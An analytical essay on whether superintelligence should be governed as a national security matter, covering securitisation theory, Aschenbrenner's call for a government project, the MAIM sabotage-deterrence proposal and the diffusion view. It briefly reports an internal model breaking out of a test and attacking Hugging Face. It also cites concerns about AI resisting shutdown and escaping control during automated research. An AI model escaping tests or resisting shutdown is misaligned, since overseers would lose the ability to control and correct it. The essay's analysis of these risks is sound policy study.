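# When Superintelligence Should Be Treated as a National Security Matter

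## What it means to treat a technology as a national security matter

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The term sets a higher standard than "frontier AI", which refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A government that expects superintelligence, or thinks it possible, has to decide which of its powers to use on the companies trying to build it.

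A government can treat the development of superintelligence as commerce and industry. Ordinary company, competition and product law then applies, and the government uses industrial policy, such as subsidies, tariffs or easier permits for data centres, to influence which industries the country has and how they grow. Alternatively, it can treat the work as a national security matter, much as governments treat nuclear weapons, and use secrecy, emergency orders and direct control over who may build or have the technology.

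Ordinary policy and security policy overlap in practice. A subsidy for chip factories may have a military motive, and an army may buy AI software the way it buys office furniture. The most important difference is who decides and who can object. A company that dislikes a tax rule can read it, challenge it in court and lobby the legislature, and outside economists can check whether the rule worked. Security powers remove some of those checks, usually on the ground that there is no time for them or that openness would help an enemy. This is a real loss, and a government that uses such powers should explain why the ordinary rules would not be enough.

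### How an issue becomes a security matter

Scholars of international relations call the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a security matter securitisation. The term comes from the Copenhagen School, a group around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. Many of their colleagues wanted to widen "security" beyond armies to include poverty, the environment and human rights. Wæver was wary of this. His 1995 chapter, *Securitization and Desecuritization*, argued that the word keeps its military associations, so calling pollution a security problem invites a state-led, defence-style response. The chapter also borrowed the concept of a speech act from the philosophy of language. A speech act is an utterance that does something instead of describing something, such as making a promise or naming a ship. On this account, an official who calls a development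 a security problem is claiming a "special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it".

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) developed this into a full theory in *Security*, and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) breaks that theory into its parts. A securitising actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister or a general, declares that something is in mortal danger. That thing, called the referent object, is most often a state, but it can be an economy, a religious community or an animal species, so long as it has a legitimate claim to survive. The danger has to be existential, meaning that if nobody deals with it, nothing else on the agenda will matter. The actor then asks for exceptional measures outside ordinary politics and law-making. An audience, which may be the public, a parliament or a circle of officials, has to agree. Until it does, the actor has made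 only a "securitising move".

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* is an example. The actor is Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) identify the referent object as the "free world", represented by the United States, and the main source of danger as China. The exceptional measure is a state takeover of advanced AI, which the policy writer Anton Leicht says the essay treated as a foregone conclusion (*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*). The audience is presumably Washington. An essay cannot securitise anything by itself, and whether this one persuaded its audience has to be judged by what officials did afterwards.

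The size of a danger does not determine whether governments treat it as a security matter. Critical Legal Thinking gives the example of road traffic, which kills far more people each year than terrorism does. Governments handle traffic with ordinary law, but since September 2001 they have responded to terrorism with mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights, and war.

The theory is weak on the role of the audience. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field, reports that the Copenhagen School never made clear what counts as acceptance or whose acceptance counts. The review cites Paul Roe's work on the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, when Tony Blair failed to persuade the public but won the vote in Parliament, and the invasion went ahead. Something similar could easily happen with AI, since a government may already hold the statutory powers it wants and need to persuade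 hardly anyone. In *Security and the Environment*, Floyd proposed a test that avoids this difficulty by counting securitisation as having happened when the relevant agent changes its behaviour and justifies the change by the threat. Floyd applied the test to American environmental policy in the 1990s and found that the Clinton administrations' practice did not match their talk of environmental security. Floyd concluded that the government itself had benefited, not the American people it had promised to protect.

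Superintelligence may be unusually easy to securitise, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous it is. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) predicts that everyday commercial AI will resist the security label because people who use it at work can check frightening claims against their own experience. Nobody can do that with an abstract future system. This argument is a deduction from theory and deserves only limited weight, but it is a reason to require more than a vivid scenario before granting exceptional powers.

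### What the theory leaves open

Securitisation theory does not tell a government what to do. Taureck (2006), in *Securitization theory and securitization studies*, argues that the theory explains what security does, and that analysts cannot derive from it a view of what security should be. In a passage that Floyd quotes, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde themselves decline to "peek behind" an act of securitisation to decide whether the threat is real.

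They regarded security as "a failure to deal with issues of normal politics" and preferred, in the long run, to move issues back into ordinary bargaining, which they called desecuritisation. They allowed exceptions, such as a state facing an implacable aggressor. Taureck treats this preference as a political opinion that does not follow from the theory. Floyd objects to the preference itself, arguing that only someone who values democratic procedure above everything else would consider suspending it always wrong. A person who cares more about preventing misery might accept the suspension if it benefited ordinary people rather than the powerful.

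The theory does not support two inferences common in arguments about AI: that AI must be a security threat because presidents and generals now speak of it as one, and that the threat is imaginary because scholars describe threats as "constructed". A constructed threat is one that somebody had to persuade an audience of, and it can still be real. Judging whether a threat justifies exceptional measures requires moral criteria, which Floyd (2022) observed that the discipline did not have in any systematic form.

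### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

The original theory sharply divides normal politics from emergency politics, but much policy fits neither category. Governments prepare for floods and pandemics for decades as a matter of national security, for example, without suspending any rules. *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) distinguishes threat politics, which deals with direct causes of harm such as an enemy about to attack, from risk politics, which deals with the conditions that make harm possible and leads to long-term precaution.

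Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2023) used the distinction in *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* to examine how Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands prepare for climate change. They found some risk-based securitisation that its practitioners presented as business as usual. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted the resulting framework to AI. The framework has three logics.

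| | Threat-based securitisation | Risk-based securitisation | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How speakers describe the issue | Direct harm to something whose survival is at stake | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something governable, which people can measure and adjust |
| What policy aims at | Defence against an outside threat | Better governance and more resilience | The greatest benefit, through trade-offs with other goods |
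| What it permits | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action | Precautionary measures, including safety margins | Compromise between competing goods |

Suppose a model could help someone design a dangerous virus. Under the threat logic, the government might seize the model and forbid its makers to discuss it. Under the risk logic, it would require tests and safeguards before release, and make them stricter than the known danger requires. In ordinary politics, legislators would weigh the model's value to medicine against the chance of misuse, and perhaps settle on a liability rule.

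Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe drawbacks to both security logics, threat and risk. Talk of threats sustains a sense of permanent crisis, diverts resources from other priorities and lets governments bypass their usual procedures. Talk of risk can make insecurity feel normal and endless, and lead people to police themselves.

Scholars disagree on whether the risk logic counts as securitisation. Corry says it is distinct, while *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens* (2023) places threat and risk on one continuum, as stronger and weaker degrees of securitisation. Corry's division is more useful for deciding when exceptional powers are justified. If every precaution counts as securitisation, then crash tests for cars are a security measure, and the answer to whether a state should securitise AI is trivially yes. The Dutch study does offer a practical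 way to tell the two logics apart, which is to examine a policy's words, the people in charge and the tools. "Probability" and "resilience", risk scientists and risk models indicate a risk logic, while "survival" and "emergency", military officials and surveillance indicate a threat logic. The people and the tools are probably better evidence than the words, because a government can change its vocabulary quickly.

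### The language of twenty-five American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied the three logics to 25 texts about AI from the United States. The texts came from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations and experts, and the press, for which they chose CNN and *The New York Times* as representative outlets. They labelled passages with 30 codes, some drawn from the theory and some added after a first reading, then counted how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together.

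"Security" appeared 1,367 times and "risk" 1,135 times, compared with 659 for "control", 575 for "militarization", 457 for "regulation", 383 for "threat" and 255 for "adversary". "Regulation" appeared together with "risk" 66 times, but with "threat" only 7 times and with "adversary" once.

The main finding is that American government bodies use both security logics, and which one they use tends to depend on the institution. The study's clearest contrast is between President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body created to advise the president and Congress. "Regulation" made up 20.32% of codings in the order and 3.34% in the report, while "militarization" made up 1.60% and 10.67%. The commission mentioned China 696 times. Two of the texts used no security logic at all, including a 2024 State Department statement.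 Most of the scientific organisations and experts treated humanity as the thing to protect, which the literature calls macrosecuritisation.

This evidence is of some use as a description of how officials and experts talked. It is weak evidence that institutions shape beliefs about AI, because a commission set up to think about national security will write about armed forces. The two documents also come from different presidencies, which could explain the contrast. Most of the threat-minded texts date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-minded ones from Biden's, but the study left this explanation open because there were too few texts and a 2020 Trump order does not fit the pattern well. The word "risk" is also an unreliable marker of the milder logic, since the study found "militarization" more often with "risk" (27 times) than with "adversary" (18) or "threat" (11). The sample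 of 25 texts, all American and none later than 2024, cannot support much statistical analysis, and word counts cannot establish what any agency did.

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China, and concludes that the impulse to treat AI as a security matter is global, while the measures that follow depend on local institutions. In China, for instance, officials treat threats as challenges to social stability and national development, and the state responds with comprehensive regulation.

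For deciding policy, the most useful part of Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's article is its discussion of which AI rules need securitisation. Biden's order made developers of models above a certain threshold report on their training and test results. Governments impose similar rules on drug makers and airlines without declaring an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think a system in which the government registers, monitors and controls every model above some level of capability would probably require securitisation first.

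### From consumer electronics to the Manhattan Project

Leicht describes securitisation as a spectrum based on who controls a technology. Computers, microelectronics and the internet lie near one end, where private companies make most of the decisions. Energy production is somewhere in the middle. Aircraft carriers and the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, lie at the other end. AI moves toward that end whenever decisions about developing, spreading or using it pass from civilian and commercial hands to the national security apparatus. Strategic importance alone does not determine a technology's place on the spectrum, since the internet has stayed largely commercial even though it matters enormously to every modern state.

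The usual policy instruments can be arranged along the same line, starting from the commercial end.

- **Procurement.** The government buys AI systems or services from companies, which remain free to sell to others. It gains influence as a customer, and a large enough customer can have a great deal.
- **Export control.** A company needs a licence before goods, software or knowledge reach foreign countries or persons. Sales at home can go on as before. The United States used this power on AI models in 2026.
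- **Compulsory testing.** Developers must examine a model for dangerous abilities and show the government the results. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, would have them write a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system, report incidents afterwards, and involve a government agency in revising their safety and security procedures. Ortega's models include civil aviation and nuclear power.
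- **Licensing.** Nobody may build or release a system of a given kind without permission, so that the burden falls on the developer to obtain approval and the state can refuse.
- **Classification.** The state makes information secret and decides who may know it. Leicht's worry is that outside experts then lose their standing to disagree, since officials can always reply that the critics have not seen the real capabilities.
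- **State ownership.** This runs from a minority stake in an AI company to full nationalisation, or to a government laboratory that builds the system itself.

The order is only approximate. A sweeping export ban can hurt a company more than a light licence does. A single scale also combines how much the state controls with how much it hides, and these can vary independently. A state railway is closely controlled but has a public timetable, while a private contractor may work on a secret project and keep its shareholders. Most of the instruments also have peaceful uses. Governments license medicines and own post offices, for example, and this is not considered securitisation. Placing a measure on the scale requires knowing who administers it, on what legal basis, and whether a court or a legislature can undo it.

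There are four competing positions on how far along the spectrum superintelligence belongs. Aschenbrenner and others expect it to bring a "decisive and overwhelming military advantage" (quoted in Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*) and would treat its whole development as a national security matter. Leicht and other sceptics of securitisation would govern AI first as commerce and industry, under civilian law and in open debate. Many scientists see superintelligence as a danger to every state and want governments to meet it together on behalf of humanity. Others would reserve security powers for particular inputs and capabilities, such as the most advanced chips or help with biological weapons, and leave the rest of AI to ordinary politics.

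## The view that superintelligence as a whole is a national security matter

People who hold this view think the military consequences of superintelligence will come before its peaceful uses, and will be so large that no government could responsibly leave its development to private companies. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* contains the fullest version of the argument, which goes step by step from automated AI research to a government project.

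### From automated research to military dominance

The argument begins with the job of an AI researcher, which Aschenbrenner describes in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* as reading papers, having an idea, testing it and interpreting the result, all on a computer. AI could therefore take over AI research before it takes over biology, which needs laboratories, or factory work, which needs robots. Aschenbrenner thought AI could do the job as well as the best people by the end of 2027, and that by then the world would have, or nearly have, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all or nearly all intellectual work.

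A lab with such a system could run many copies of it. Aschenbrenner's estimate assumes tens of millions of chips comparable to Nvidia's A100, each costing about $1 an hour. At 2024 prices, $1 bought about 33,000 tokens of model output (a token is a word or part of one), so the chips would produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, that output equals the thinking of nearly 200 million people. If the lab kept half the chips for experiments, it could still run about 100 million automated researchers, compared with the few hundred human researchers a leading lab had.

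Better algorithms had been making AI about three times as efficient each year. Ten years at that rate would multiply efficiency by about 100,000, which Aschenbrenner compares to the jump from GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote shaky paragraphs, to GPT-4. If automated researchers worked only ten times as fast as human ones, they would make ten years of progress in one and produce systems far more capable than any human expert.

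The main obstacle is computing power, because ideas must be tested in experiments and the supply of chips does not grow with the number of researchers. Aschenbrenner grants this and so estimates a tenfold acceleration rather than a millionfold one. Automated researchers could test ideas on small models, choose experiments better and make fewer mistakes. Colleagues at AI labs agreed with Aschenbrenner that avoiding bugs and running only worthwhile experiments could cut the computing needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. That is informal evidence for a number on which the whole timetable depends. Aschenbrenner also reports a good objection from a friend, James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to progress at the leading labs if extra research effort matters so much. Perhaps researchers without large computers add little, in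 which case most of the 100 million automated ones would be idle. A version of the argument that assumes slower progress survives this objection, because its military conclusion requires only a lead that rivals cannot close in time.

The superintelligent systems would then work on weapons. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner imagines a century of military invention arriving in less than a decade, and uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how decisive a lead of 20 to 30 years can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. On this account, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. It might even defeat nuclear deterrence, because better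 sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build enough interceptors to stop the remaining missiles.

The Gulf War is good evidence that a large gap in deployed weapons can decide a war. It is much weaker evidence that a lead in research would produce such a gap within a few years, because the coalition had spent decades building its weapons and training with them. Aschenbrenner concedes that unknown frictions could slow things down.

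Aschenbrenner expects China to compete seriously for superintelligence, by building power stations faster than the United States can and by stealing American algorithms, and fears that a dictator with superintelligence could rule permanently. Aschenbrenner also doubts that an arms control treaty could hold, since a country that secretly broke it might gain a decisive advantage within months, and so concludes that democracies must stay well ahead. A two-year lead would give them time to stop for six months and fix a safety problem, but a two-month lead would not.

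### Why private labs could not keep it

A lead in AI is worth little if a rival can copy the technology. A finished model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who steals the file has the model. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner worries even more about algorithmic secrets, which could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger, and which a researcher could explain in one conversation. Google DeepMind, perhaps the best protected of the labs, admitted in 2024 that it was at level 0 of a security scale on which level 4 offers some chance of defending against the most capable states. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab, though it warns that a national project would also be hard to secure.

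Aschenbrenner's remedy includes datacentres disconnected from outside networks, guards like those at a secure military base, and researchers who accept constant monitoring. Companies cannot threaten leakers with prison, and they lack intelligence agencies' expertise. A security expert he consulted thought that if China made stealing the weights its top priority, it could probably succeed even after a crash security programme by the companies alone.

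According to a report by RAND, a non-profit policy research organisation, algorithmic insights are far harder to contain than weights, which can be kept in one guarded place, because the insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A government project would therefore protect the weights better than the insights. If Aschenbrenner is right about how much the insights matter, the project would preserve less of the American lead than the argument requires.

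The chapter *IV. The Project* adds two reasons for government control that do not depend on the threat of spying. First, Aschenbrenner thinks a chief executive should not control superintelligence, just as one should not control the nuclear arsenal. He trusts courts, Congress and the norms of the armed forces more than the unusual boards AI companies have invented for themselves. Second, if a model showed signs of being unsafe during a race, someone would have to decide whether to delay the next one, and competing companies would find it hard to slow down together.

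The project need not be formally nationalised. Aschenbrenner expects an arrangement like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the AI labs, the cloud companies and the government, with money from Congress and a few hundred core researchers at a secure site. Military uses would stay with the government. Once the danger had passed, companies would develop civilian products, much as Boeing built the 707 airliner with technology from its bombers. Close allies would join the project, and other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they agreed not to build superintelligence themselves.

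Aschenbrenner presents his main claim as a description of what will happen, which is that the United States will have such a project by 2027 or 2028, whether or not it is a good idea. But he also calls the project the only sane option and prefers an early start, so he is recommending it too. Critics say that such predictions help bring about what they predict. A commentary in Small Wars Journal calls the essay's timeline predictions remarkably accurate so far. This supports Aschenbrenner's forecasts of AI progress, but it is little evidence for his forecast of a government project, which is due between late 2026 and 2028 and concerns politics more than technology.

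### The call for a Manhattan Project

The idea soon gained official support. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made its first recommendation that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China, and all 12 members voted for the report. The report defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which describes superintelligence.

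The commission asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and datacentre companies, and to direct the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating". This is the highest priority in the American system for defence orders, and suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before others. These powers are considerable, but they are much closer to procurement than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests.

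In an interview for Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), the commissioner Michael Kuiken pointed out that the original Manhattan Project also relied on contracts with industry. He argued for urgency on the grounds that Americans should expect China to surprise them and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had moved ahead. This argument treats a programme as insurance, so it can justify one without any evidence that China is racing. But it can justify almost any programme, because a lack of evidence never counts against it. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken accepted that there were risks and said most people would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese one. His answer leaves open whether any owner could control AGI.

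### Three threats instead of one

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree that superintelligence is "inescapably a matter of national security" but think a Manhattan Project would be a dangerous mistake. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They consider superintelligence a security matter because of three threats.

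The first is competition between states. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI chips to become a source of economic power, because a country with more chips can run more AI workers. They also expect AI to help invent "superweapons". Some, such as a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure, would let a state dominate its rivals without disabling their nuclear forces. Others, such as sensors that can locate submarines underwater, would remove rivals' nuclear deterrent and could give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power.

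Terrorism is the second. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a similar group could use AI to make a far deadlier biological weapon. They argue that attackers have the advantage, because a virus spreads faster than anyone can develop a cure, and power grids and water systems may run for years on software with known flaws.

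The third threat is loss of control. People might gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they could not take them back, or one person might release a dangerous system on purpose. Control could also fail during what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Like Aschenbrenner, they think even a tenfold overall acceleration would fit a decade of progress into a year, and they think running such a process at full speed would probably lead to loss of control. They fear that leaders in a race would accept a risk of 10% or more. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

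This broader argument has an advantage over Aschenbrenner's because it supports some security measures even if no country ever gains a decisive military lead. But the three threats do not all support treating superintelligence as a whole as a security matter. The threat from terrorists is a reason to restrict models that can help make a pathogen or attack a power grid, and governments could do that while leaving the rest of AI alone.

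The strategy also has three parts. Deterrence is for rival great powers. Nonproliferation is meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, in roughly the way that governments control enriched uranium. Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence naming the recipient, inspectors would check that the recipient still had the chips, and the chips could report their location and shut down in the wrong country. Developers would have to protect their model weights and block malicious use. Much of the third part, competitiveness, is industrial policy with a security motive. It covers military drones, easier immigration for AI scientists, legal rules for AI agents, and chip factories at home so that a crisis over Taiwan does not cut off the supply.

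### How threatened sabotage is supposed to deter

Hendrycks and colleagues call their form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Suppose one state starts a crash programme to build superintelligence. If it loses control of the system, every other state is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dictate terms to them. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the programme either way, and they can probably do so. Knowing this, the first state has little to gain from starting. The rivals' options form a ladder of rising severity:

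1. spying on the developer's staff, devices and internal messages
2. covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often
3. open cyberattacks on datacentres or the power plants that supply them
4. physical attacks on the same targets
5. broader hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI

The authors believe this situation already exists and that states need only recognise it. They do not think a state could escape it by burying its datacentres, because construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. The resulting standoff would delay superintelligence and give states a reason to accept inspections, which could eventually allow development to continue more safely.

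MAIM is less like mutual assured destruction than its name suggests. Mutual assured destruction deters a state from attacking because its victim could still strike back, whereas MAIM is meant to stop a state from building superintelligence because its rivals would sabotage the project. Those rivals have to act before any harm occurs, based on a forecast about someone else's research.

### Whether the deterrent would work

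A rival has to know about a project to threaten it. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a rival needs only an unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the messaging service, to spy on most AI companies, and that satellites can spot large datacentres. They add that a state able to sabotage a project can demand the right to inspect it. They also suggest that AI inspectors could examine a rival's code and report only whether it complied with an agreement, though they call this idea speculative.

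These replies make a fairly convincing case that states could detect a rival's project, but a weaker case that they could track its progress. A satellite image of a datacentre does not show whether the AI systems running there are serving customers or developing more advanced AI. The replies also rely on the poor security that Aschenbrenner wants to end. If the United States secured its labs, China would know less about them and find covert sabotage harder, so it might have to choose between doing nothing and using force. Governments therefore probably cannot have both the secrecy of Aschenbrenner's project and the stability of MAIM.

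The red line is also hard to define. The paper distinguishes destabilising projects from ordinary AI services, and fully autonomous AI research from research in which AI merely assists. The second distinction is clear on paper, but a lab could cross that line gradually, with no identifiable day on which it did so. In practice the trigger is subjective, since the paper predicts sabotage whenever "any" rival believes a project poses an unacceptable risk. It calls for governments to spell out the escalation ladder in advance, but acknowledges that defining thresholds is among the problems with no lasting technical solution. This leaves the central term of the deterrent undefined. A paper from OpenAI suggests that the closest precedent may be the early Cold War, when a new security order took decades of work and there were "harrowing close calls", but Aschenbrenner's timetable would not allow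 that much time.

Sabotage could also escalate into war. A government that loses its most valuable project may retaliate, possibly with weapons, and the states in question have nuclear arsenals. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that physical attacks are probably unnecessary and that states should develop better cyberattacks to avoid them. They also propose building datacentres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and keeping chips away from reckless governments. They want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes an attack on a datacentre for the start of a wider war.

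These measures would help, but two of them conflict. The proposal recommends covert cyberattacks partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, so sabotage can pass for an accident. But a developer who blames a software bug learns nothing about a rival's resolve and will try again. Sabotage deters only when the victim knows who did it, and then the victim also knows whom to retaliate against. It seems plausible that a great power might attack an AI project for the reasons the proposal gives, but much less plausible that the conflict would end there.

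### Disagreement about racing

In a note to *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner also predicts a strong incentive to disable enemy datacentres before one side pulls irreversibly ahead, and the chapter concludes that the United States should protect its own datacentres and win. Hendrycks and colleagues see this incentive as a reason not to attempt a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They argue that the project would be visible from space and would have to employ many Chinese nationals, and they do not believe China would wait for it to succeed. They expect the typical outcome to be severe escalation. They also reject leaving companies alone, and they reject a voluntary moratorium because no state could verify that the others had stopped.

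Others try to combine speed with caution. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, calls on the "Free World" to win the race and to avert the existential risks the winner would still face. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no side on whether the government should centralise development, but sets out what a project would need if it did. It would need a board with legal power to stop the training of new models, set risk levels at which work must halt, and a willingness to abandon the race if nobody could make the systems safe. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless project could damage national security more than leaving development with companies. She also warns that the president's power to create one under the Defense Production Act, a law on directing industry for national defence, is contested without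 backing from Congress or the courts.

RAND's Jim Mitre treats racing as one of the security problems. Testifying before a Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked what the government would do if a lab announced a model equal to a million of the best programmers. The five problems are:

- a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to respond
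- broader shifts in what makes countries powerful
- AI that teaches non-experts to build dangerous weapons
- AI systems that act independently and resist being turned off
- instability while countries compete to develop AGI

The last problem can arise before AGI exists. If two governments believe that AGI is close and that the first to have it will win, they may build up arms or strike early. The papers in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether the ambiguous period before AGI could be the most dangerous one. In a June talk hosted by SMA (2025), a Pentagon research programme, Mitre added that progress on one of the five problems may make others worse. For example, a rush to get the wonder weapon first would add to the instability.

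Mitre's position is the most cautious of those described here. Mitre wants the security establishment to take AGI seriously and plan for it, but does not ask it to take over development. Mitre also doubts the importance of being first, and argues in the testimony, citing the political scientist Michael Horowitz's work on military innovation, that adopting a new technology has historically mattered more than making the breakthrough. If that holds for AI, a country could build superintelligence first and still lose the advantage to a rival whose armed forces and industries made better use of it.

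## The view that AI should be governed first as commerce and industry

Supporters of this view accept that AI will matter a great deal to national power. They think private companies under civilian law will develop it faster and spread it more widely than a security programme would. They also think anyone who wants exceptional powers should have to show what those powers would add. Civilian law can still be strict, with safety rules and liability for developers.

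### Why private industry might be enough

No private company in 1942 would have paid to build an atomic bomb, so the American government had to. Leicht argued in March 2025 that AI development doesn't need government funding, because the work that leads to more advanced systems also produces products that people already buy. A model that writes useful code earns money, and investors then fund a better one in the hope of larger returns. Several American labs also compete so closely that none can slow down. A state takeover could make returns so uncertain that investors leave, and taxpayers would then have to pay for the datacentres and training runs.

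Leicht also saw few signs at the time that either great power wanted a takeover. When President Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he spoke almost entirely of civilian risks and benefits. The Chinese Communist Party was involved with AI companies much as it was with carmakers, and far less than with its military contractors.

Leicht's precedents for leaving a strategic technology in private hands are consumer electronics, computers and the internet, but their history is not purely commercial. The Pentagon funded the network that grew into the internet, and the US government later restricted exports of encryption software. By 2025, export controls on advanced chips also gave American AI companies some protection. The precedents therefore support a commercial industry with a few security measures, and Leicht allows for some military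 procurement.

A market that builds AI quickly will not necessarily build it safely. The policy writer Dean Ball, in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, fears that officials will over-regulate AI, but concedes that markets and liability law often deal badly with rare catastrophes. He was responding to Mythos, a model with extraordinary hacking abilities, which Anthropic, a leading American lab, had held back from the public. Leicht's argument about investment explains who should pay for AI, but does little to settle whether civilian regulators could prevent a disaster.

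### National power through adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers a historical argument for Mitre's doubt about the importance of being first. As Wellisz (2024) explains in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Ding thinks the winner is the country that spreads a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, most broadly through its economy. In his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding rejects the view, held by many scholars, that a country rises by dominating a few new industries before anyone else and collecting the profits. He reasons in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that a technology has no effect until people use it, and that nearly every sector can use a general-purpose technology.

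*The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership* (Ding, 2024) looks for institutions that help a country spread a technology, whereas the standard explanation looks for those that help it monopolise innovation. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the greater industrial power, which Ding attributes to the wide use of machine tools and a large supply of ordinary engineers. Japan led in important parts of electronics in the 1980s but never overtook the United States, where computers spread further through the economy.

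If Ding is right, a model that only people with a security clearance may use will raise productivity in very few parts of the economy. Theft would also be less alarming, because a country that steals a model still needs an economy that can put it to use. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* reports that China is much weaker at this than most accounts assume.

The theory explains how economic power shifts over decades, so it cannot rule out a sudden military advantage in the meantime. It is also based on a few industrial revolutions, none of which involved a technology that could do its own research. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, reports a workshop's conclusion that automated AI research could give whoever does it a rapidly compounding advantage. In that case, a lead could grow inside one laboratory before any other business had adopted the technology. The conclusion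 is a judgement about what could happen, and Clark, who endorses it, co-founded Anthropic.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the argument from diffusion to AI. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish inventing AI methods from two later steps, turning the methods into products and getting people and organisations to use those products well, and they expect these steps to stay slow however fast the methods improve. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned whole factories around it. Self-driving cars took two decades because their developers could not safely let them learn by trial and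 error on the road, whereas the game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself.

Slow change would give governments time to regulate sector by sector. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, over nonproliferation, which is one of the three parts of *Superintelligence Strategy*. They also hold that a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, such as forecasts of superintelligence.

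But the essay explicitly leaves out military AI. When Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to nuclear power, which never caused an arms race, they are discussing accidents with civilian products. Aschenbrenner's case is about weapons, so the essay does not answer it.

In the spring of 2026, the American economy still looked much as proponents of this view had predicted. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) cited average growth, unemployment below 5% and rising wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Thompson still thought AI's dangers were abnormal enough to justify "extraordinary" regulation. By August, according to *Locked Down* (Leicht, 2026), an internal OpenAI model had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being instructed to. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the model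 acted of its own volition and argues that new risks usually look much like old ones, but it grants that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

Hacking is a difficult case for the diffusion argument, since a hacker can use a new AI capability without redesigning a factory. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in their reply to Thompson, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They say that safety from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They are hopeful because earlier tools could find software flaws on a scale no person could match, and defenders made good use of those same tools and of their better access to their own systems. They admit that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk in the meantime, and that resilience needs money and coordination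 that the federal government has been poor at providing.

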